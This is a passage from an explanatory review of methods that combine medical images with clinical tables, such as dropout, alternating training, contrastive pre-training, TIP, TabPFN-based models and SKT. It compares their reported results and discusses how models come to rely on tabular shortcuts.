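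| Cancer within one year | 0.700 | 0.780 | 0.925 | 0.926 |
| Cancer within two years | 0.729 | 0.732 | 0.837 | 0.857 |

The method did not lower performance when both inputs were present. The same model with ordinary training scored 0.837, 0.919 and 0.847 on the three tasks, slightly below the scores in the last column.

It's harder to say how much the dropout helped the image branch, because Gu and colleagues don't report how the ordinarily trained model performs on scans alone. They also froze the image network, so dropout could only change how the later layers use its features. The results show that those layers can learn to work without a table, but not that dropout strengthens an image branch that joint training has left undertrained.

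Adding the scan to the table improved prediction of cancer within a year by only 0.001. Gu and colleagues attribute this to measurements of size and shape in the table. Such measurements normally come from the scan, which would make them post-imaging fields that duplicate information available to the image branch. The team had also used SHAP to keep only the 16 most relevant fields, which tends to select fields of this kind. Dropout can't make a scan add information that the table already contains, though it can keep a model usable when the table is missing.

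### Training the branches in turn

Huang and Yang (2026), in *Harmonized Tabular-Image Fusion via Gradient-Aligned Alternating Learning*, train the image and tabular branches in alternate steps, without a shared error. Each branch makes its own prediction and learns from its own error, so when the tabular branch already classifies a patient correctly, this no longer reduces what the image branch can learn from that patient.

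The two branches still use the same final classifier, and a step that helps one can undo the other's progress. Let g be the classifier's gradient for the branch whose turn it is, and g_p its gradient for the other branch. If their dot product is negative, the two gradients conflict. Huang and Yang then replace g with

g′ = g + v·g_p, where v = max(0, (ε − g·g_p) / |g_p|²)

and ε is a small constant. Take g = (3, −1), g_p = (0, 1) and ε = 0. The dot product is −1, so v is 1 and g′ is (3, 0). The correction removes the part of the step that would have harmed the other branch and keeps the rest. If the gradients don't conflict, v is zero (or close to it) and the step hardly changes. Huang and Yang calculate g_p only from the cases about which the other branch is least certain.

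They average the two branches' scores to make the final prediction. They tested the method on photographs of cars, scenes and faces, each with a table of attributes. The car task has 286 possible car models, so guessing would be right about 0.3% of the time.

| Training on the car data | Both inputs | Image alone | Table alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate models | – | 87.4% | 87.4% |
| Joint training with concatenation | 87.9% | 0.6% | 87.9% |
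| Joint training with rescaled gradients (OGM) | 87.8% | 0.8% | 87.8% |
| Alternating training | 97.0% | 85.5% | 87.6% |
| Alternating training with the full correction | 99.2% | 90.6% | 91.9% |

The second row shows an extreme case of a model that makes almost no use of the image. Its image branch was barely better than guessing, and adding the image to the tabular data raised accuracy by only 0.01 points, although a separate network could identify most of the cars from the photos. OGM, an earlier method that changes the size of each branch's gradient, did not help, but training the branches alternately was enough to restore most of the image branch's accuracy. Weighting the losses by how fast each branch overfits is a method similar to OGM.

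However, concatenation doesn't always fail this badly on these cars. Jia and colleagues also trained a concatenation model on them, which reached 95.3%, and by their measure the image accounted for 61% of its performance. The size of the improvement Huang and Yang report therefore depends partly on how poorly their version of joint training worked.

It is also unclear whether the method would transfer to medicine, because none of the images are medical scans. The car photos show the answer clearly and the dataset is large, whereas an image branch trained on a thousand X-rays may reduce its own error by memorising them. Averaging the two scores also has the usual weakness of late fusion.

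### Matching scans to tables before the diagnosis

Pre-training can strengthen the image branch before it learns any diagnoses. In *Best of Both Worlds*, Hager, Menten and Rueckert (2023) were the first to pre-train an image network by matching images to tables. Their network learned to tell which table of about 120 clinical fields belonged to which heart MRI scan, using data from 40,874 participants in the UK Biobank, a large population study.

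Each branch turns its input into a vector. For patient j, the loss for the scan is

−log [exp(cos(scan_j, table_j)/τ) / Σ_k exp(cos(scan_j, table_k)/τ)]

where cos is the cosine similarity, k runs over the other patients in the batch, and τ is a constant. A second loss does the same with scans and tables exchanged. The loss falls when a scan's vector is closer to its own patient's table than to anyone else's. During this stage the team also replaced a random share of each patient's fields with values from other patients, so that the match couldn't depend on any single field.

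Afterwards they discarded the tabular branch and trained a classifier on the image features alone.

| Training of the image network | AUC, heart attack | AUC, coronary artery disease |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses only | 0.724 | 0.688 |
| Pre-training on scans alone (SimCLR), frozen | 0.737 | 0.699 |
| Pre-training on scans and tables, frozen | 0.764 | 0.745 |
| Pre-training on scans and tables, then tuned | 0.754 | 0.731 |

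Training with the tables therefore improved a model that receives only scans when it is used. Freezing the features worked better than fine-tuning them. Hager and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning on scans alone made the network lose some of what it had learned from the tables.

The seven fields that most influenced the matching all describe size and shape, such as the mass and volume of the heart's left ventricle, although only 24 of the 117 fields are of this type. Leaving out those 24 lowered the AUC for coronary disease from 0.745 to 0.722, and leaving out the other 93 lowered it to 0.737. In the lung cancer data, the classifier seems to have relied on shape measurements instead of the scan. Here they taught the image branch to measure the heart, because the classifier did not receive them when it made its diagnosis.

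Hager and colleagues did not test their network on outside data, and they used only white participants because other groups made up just 5% of the study population. They warn that the network could have learned spurious correlations as a result.

### Keeping the table, with gaps

Du, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *TIP*, extended this pre-training to models that use both inputs and must handle incomplete tables. Their loss is the plain average of three parts. The first is a matching loss like Hager and colleagues'. The second trains the model to decide whether a scan and a table belong to the same patient, using mismatched pairs chosen for their similarity. The third hides half the fields and trains the model to fill them in from the scan and the remaining fields. A learned "missing" vector replaces each hidden field, so no substitute number is needed.

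After pre-training, Du and colleagues attach three classifiers, one to the image branch, one to the tabular branch and one to the layers that combine them, and average their predictions. They compared the result with other models on the UK Biobank data, using complete tables with 75 fields:

| Model | AUC, coronary artery disease | AUC, heart attack |
|---|---|---|
| Scan alone | 0.631 | 0.595 |
| Hager and colleagues' method, scan alone | 0.747 | 0.768 |
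| Concatenation | 0.858 | 0.851 |
| TIP's design without pre-training | 0.860 | 0.842 |
| TIP | 0.864 | 0.845 |

With complete tables, the pre-training made almost no difference, and plain concatenation did about as well. It helped when Du and colleagues removed data, whether they deleted single values, random columns, or columns in order from the most or least important. With half the columns removed at random, TIP's AUC for coronary disease was 4.7 points higher than DAFT's. With half the values missing, it was still 7.2 points higher than that of Hager and colleagues' image-only model.

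This shows that TIP performs well when clinical fields are missing, but it doesn't necessarily show that TIP uses the scan to do so, since half of the 75 fields still provide a lot of clinical information. One of TIP's three classifiers reads only the image features. Its score would have helped settle the question, but the main results include only the average of all three.

A separate test does suggest that the scan contributes information. When half the numerical fields were missing, TIP filled them in with a typical error of 0.65 standard deviations, compared with 1.02 for entering the average and 0.72 for the best method that used only the table. TIP had no access to the categorical fields when it did this, so it probably inferred some of the missing values from the heart scan. This is useful when a patient's record is incomplete, but it also means that TIP is trained directly to infer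 patient traits from pixels.

*Disentangled Fine-Grained Prototype Learning for Incomplete Image-Tabular Classification* (Zhou, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a later method that can handle patients with no table. Each branch produces two sets of features, one for information that the scan and the table share and one for information found only in that branch's input. The loss penalises overlap between the two sets and differences between the shared features of the scan and those of the table. The model then summarises each set in five vectors, called prototypes, and pulls the scan's prototypes towards the table's. If a patient has no table, the final layer gives the table's features a weight of zero, so a blank table can't affect the prediction.

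Zhou and colleagues trained and tested this model with part of the data missing. The task was to classify people as healthy, mildly impaired or demented from an MRI scan and 43 clinical variables.

| Share of cases with one input missing | Accuracy, tables missing | Accuracy, scans missing |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 75.9% | 87.1% |
| 50% | 65.9% | 86.9% |
| 70% | 59.0% | 86.8% |

The model performed much worse without tables, but almost as well without scans. If it classifies about 87% of complete cases correctly, these results imply an accuracy of only 45% to 50% for people with a scan but no table. Tables are expected to have some advantage in dementia, but without an image-only baseline, it is unclear how much of that advantage comes from a weak image branch.

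The team also ran TIP and its successor STiL on the same data. With 70% of tables missing, they reached 55.1% and 55.8% respectively, about three or four points below the new method. The test set had only 191 people, so the gap could be due to chance, although the new method also ranked first on intensive-care records and car data.

### Adding a pre-trained tabular network

Unlike the methods above, two recent models strengthen the metadata branch rather than the image branch. They use TabPFN, a network trained on a huge number of artificial tables. To classify a new patient, TabPFN takes that patient's row and all the labelled training rows as input. Blank fields can be left blank.

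*TIME* (Luo, Yuan and Xu, 2025) uses a frozen TabPFN as the tabular branch and joins its output to the features of a ResNet. With concatenation and missing values replaced by medians, accuracy on the Brazilian skin photos was 79.9%, compared with 74.7% for an ordinary tabular branch and 68.0% for the photo alone. Leaving the missing values blank raised average accuracy across four ways of joining the inputs from 79.4% to 81.6%.

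Luo and colleagues conclude that filling the gaps distorts the data. Another explanation is that TabPFN used the blanks as a shortcut, because many fields in this collection are blank mainly for benign lesions. When the team hid 10% to 50% of the fields at random, accuracy fell only gradually, but that test used pet adoption data rather than scans.

*TIME* reports no metadata-only baseline for TabPFN, but *MultiModalPFN* (Kim, Song and Kim, 2026) does. TabPFN scored 82.2% on the skin data without any photos, about the same as TIME's best result of 82.1%, although the two studies divided the photos differently and Kim and colleagues tuned TabPFN further. TIME's high accuracy may therefore come almost entirely from the metadata.

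Both studies also split the skin photos at random, which probably inflates the table's score. Many patients have several photos, so many test photos have a nearly identical row in the training set, and TabPFN uses those rows when it predicts.

Kim and colleagues worry about the opposite imbalance. Their model converts the photo into several vectors, called tokens, and feeds them to TabPFN alongside the tokens for the table. TabPFN uses attention, which gives each token a weight and then averages. If there are N_I image tokens and N_T table tokens, with average weights c_I and c_T before normalisation, then the image's share of the attention is roughly

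N_I·c_I / (N_I·c_I + N_T·c_T)

If each of 21 metadata fields takes one token and all tokens receive equal attention on average, 64 image tokens would receive 75% of the attention and eight would receive 28%. Kim and colleagues therefore compress the image into a few tokens before passing them to TabPFN.

Their image network is frozen, so the table can't stop it from learning. The photos added 3.1 points to TabPFN's accuracy on skin lesions and 3.3 and 2.1 points on two sets of mammograms, which shows that the model used them. But one input can still dominate, and which one now depends on the number of tokens and how TabPFN processes them. A large share of attention doesn't guarantee that the image affects the answer. TIME favours the table more, since its tabular branch is strong from the first training step while its image branch still has to adapt to medical images.

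### Dropping the table after training

A developer can avoid dependence on the metadata table by deploying a model that takes only images as input. Hager and colleagues' model works this way, as does CHARMS, a 2024 method that matches individual table fields to individual feature maps in the image network while both branches learn the task.

Huang, Yang and Yang (2026), in *Learning Through Game*, propose a successor called SKT. The image branch and the tabular branch again share a final classifier, which learns from both, and only the image branch and the classifier go into use. In each step the classifier has a gradient g_I from the image and a gradient g_T from the table. SKT combines them as

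g′ = α_I·g_I + α_T·g_T

and chooses the weights that maximise log(g_I·g′) + log(g_T·g′). This is the Nash bargaining solution from game theory, which picks the outcome with the largest product of the two sides' gains. Suppose the gradients are at right angles, and the table's has length 4 while the image's has length 1. The solution is α_T = 0.25 and α_I = 1, so both contribute equally and the table can't dominate by having a larger gradient.

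SKT then keeps the table's weight fixed and raises the image's weight. A constant p controls the size of the increase. With p = 1.5, the image's weight in this example would rise from 1 to about 1.22. The image branch learns only from its own error, so it can benefit from the table only through the shared classifier.

On the car data, SKT's image model reached 96.6%, compared with 91.8% for CHARMS and 87.4% for a network trained on images alone. Sharing a classifier without the bargaining gave 85.5%, slightly worse than training on images alone. SKT also beat the image-only network on five other datasets, by one to three points on the three classification tasks, but none of the six datasets is medical.

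Dropping the table lowers performance when the table is informative. In Du and colleagues' comparison on heart disease, Hager and colleagues' image-only model had an AUC 0.08 to 0.11 lower than plain concatenation. A hospital that reliably records those fields would lose a good deal of accuracy by leaving them out.

An image-only model can't fail because a field is blank, but it can still rely on the same variables by inferring them from the scan. Suppose the training table records the scanner, as it did in the New York hip-fracture data. In contrastive pre-training, an image branch that recognises the scanner can rule out patients scanned on other machines as matches, which lowers the loss. With a shared classifier, training on the tabular branch can lead the classifier to associate a certain scanner with fracture, and the image branch can then reduce its own error by producing features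 that signal that scanner. Distillation from a model that uses the table carries the same risk.

Withholding the table can't reveal this shortcut, because the deployed model doesn't take the table as input. Leaving process variables out of the training table removes the extra incentive to learn the shortcut, but the image branch could still learn it from the scans alone. Neither Hager and colleagues nor the SKT paper reports a matched test set or a similar check.

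### Tests by the developers and by others

All these studies took their test cases from the same collections as their training cases, so none of them tested a model at an outside hospital. They differ in what else they checked:

| Method | Image branch tested alone | Incomplete tables | Effect when both inputs are complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout (Gu and colleagues) | Yes | Whole table only | AUC 0.005 to 0.010 above ordinary training |
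| Alternating (Huang and Yang) | Yes, on non-medical images | Whole table only | Accuracy 4 to 11 points above concatenation |
| Contrastive (Hager and colleagues) | Yes | No table in use | No table in use |
| TIP (Du and colleagues) | Not separately | Single values and columns | AUC within 0.01 of concatenation |
| Prototypes (Zhou and colleagues) | Only mixed with complete cases | Whole table only | Not in the main comparison |
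| TIME (Luo and colleagues) | Not within the fused model | Existing blanks, and random ones on pet data | Accuracy 5 to 7 points above an ordinary tabular branch |
| MultiModalPFN (Kim and colleagues) | Not in the main comparison | Existing blanks | Accuracy 2 to 3 points above the table alone |
| SKT (Huang and colleagues) | Yes, on non-medical images | No table in use | No table in use |

Jia and colleagues independently tested three of the methods on medical data in their benchmark. TIP still relied mostly on the table. On the skin photos, its image share was 0%, the same as for concatenation, and its accuracy was 71.5%, compared with 74.8% for concatenation. Its image share was 17% for mammograms and 29% for heart attacks. The skin table probably included the biopsy field, and pre-training evidently didn't stop the model from relying on it.

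The benchmark also covers two methods that use only the image once training is over. These are their accuracies, next to those of two networks trained without any table:

| Task | ResNet-50 | Hager and colleagues' method | CHARMS | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 37.0% | 37.0% | 45.2% | 57.8% |
| Breast cancer | 22.4% | 31.3% | 4.0% | 57.4% |
| Pneumonia | 71.9% | 72.4% | 72.2% | 67.7% |

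Some of these runs clearly failed. On the skin photos, Hager and colleagues' method did no better than the failed ResNet-50, and CHARMS's 4.0% for breast cancer is far worse than guessing among four classes. Jia and colleagues' skin and breast datasets were smaller than the UK Biobank and may be too small for contrastive pre-training. On pneumonia, with about 74,000 cases, both methods worked but gained less than a point over ResNet-50. For skin lesions and breast cancer, switching to a different image network helped far more than learning from the table did.
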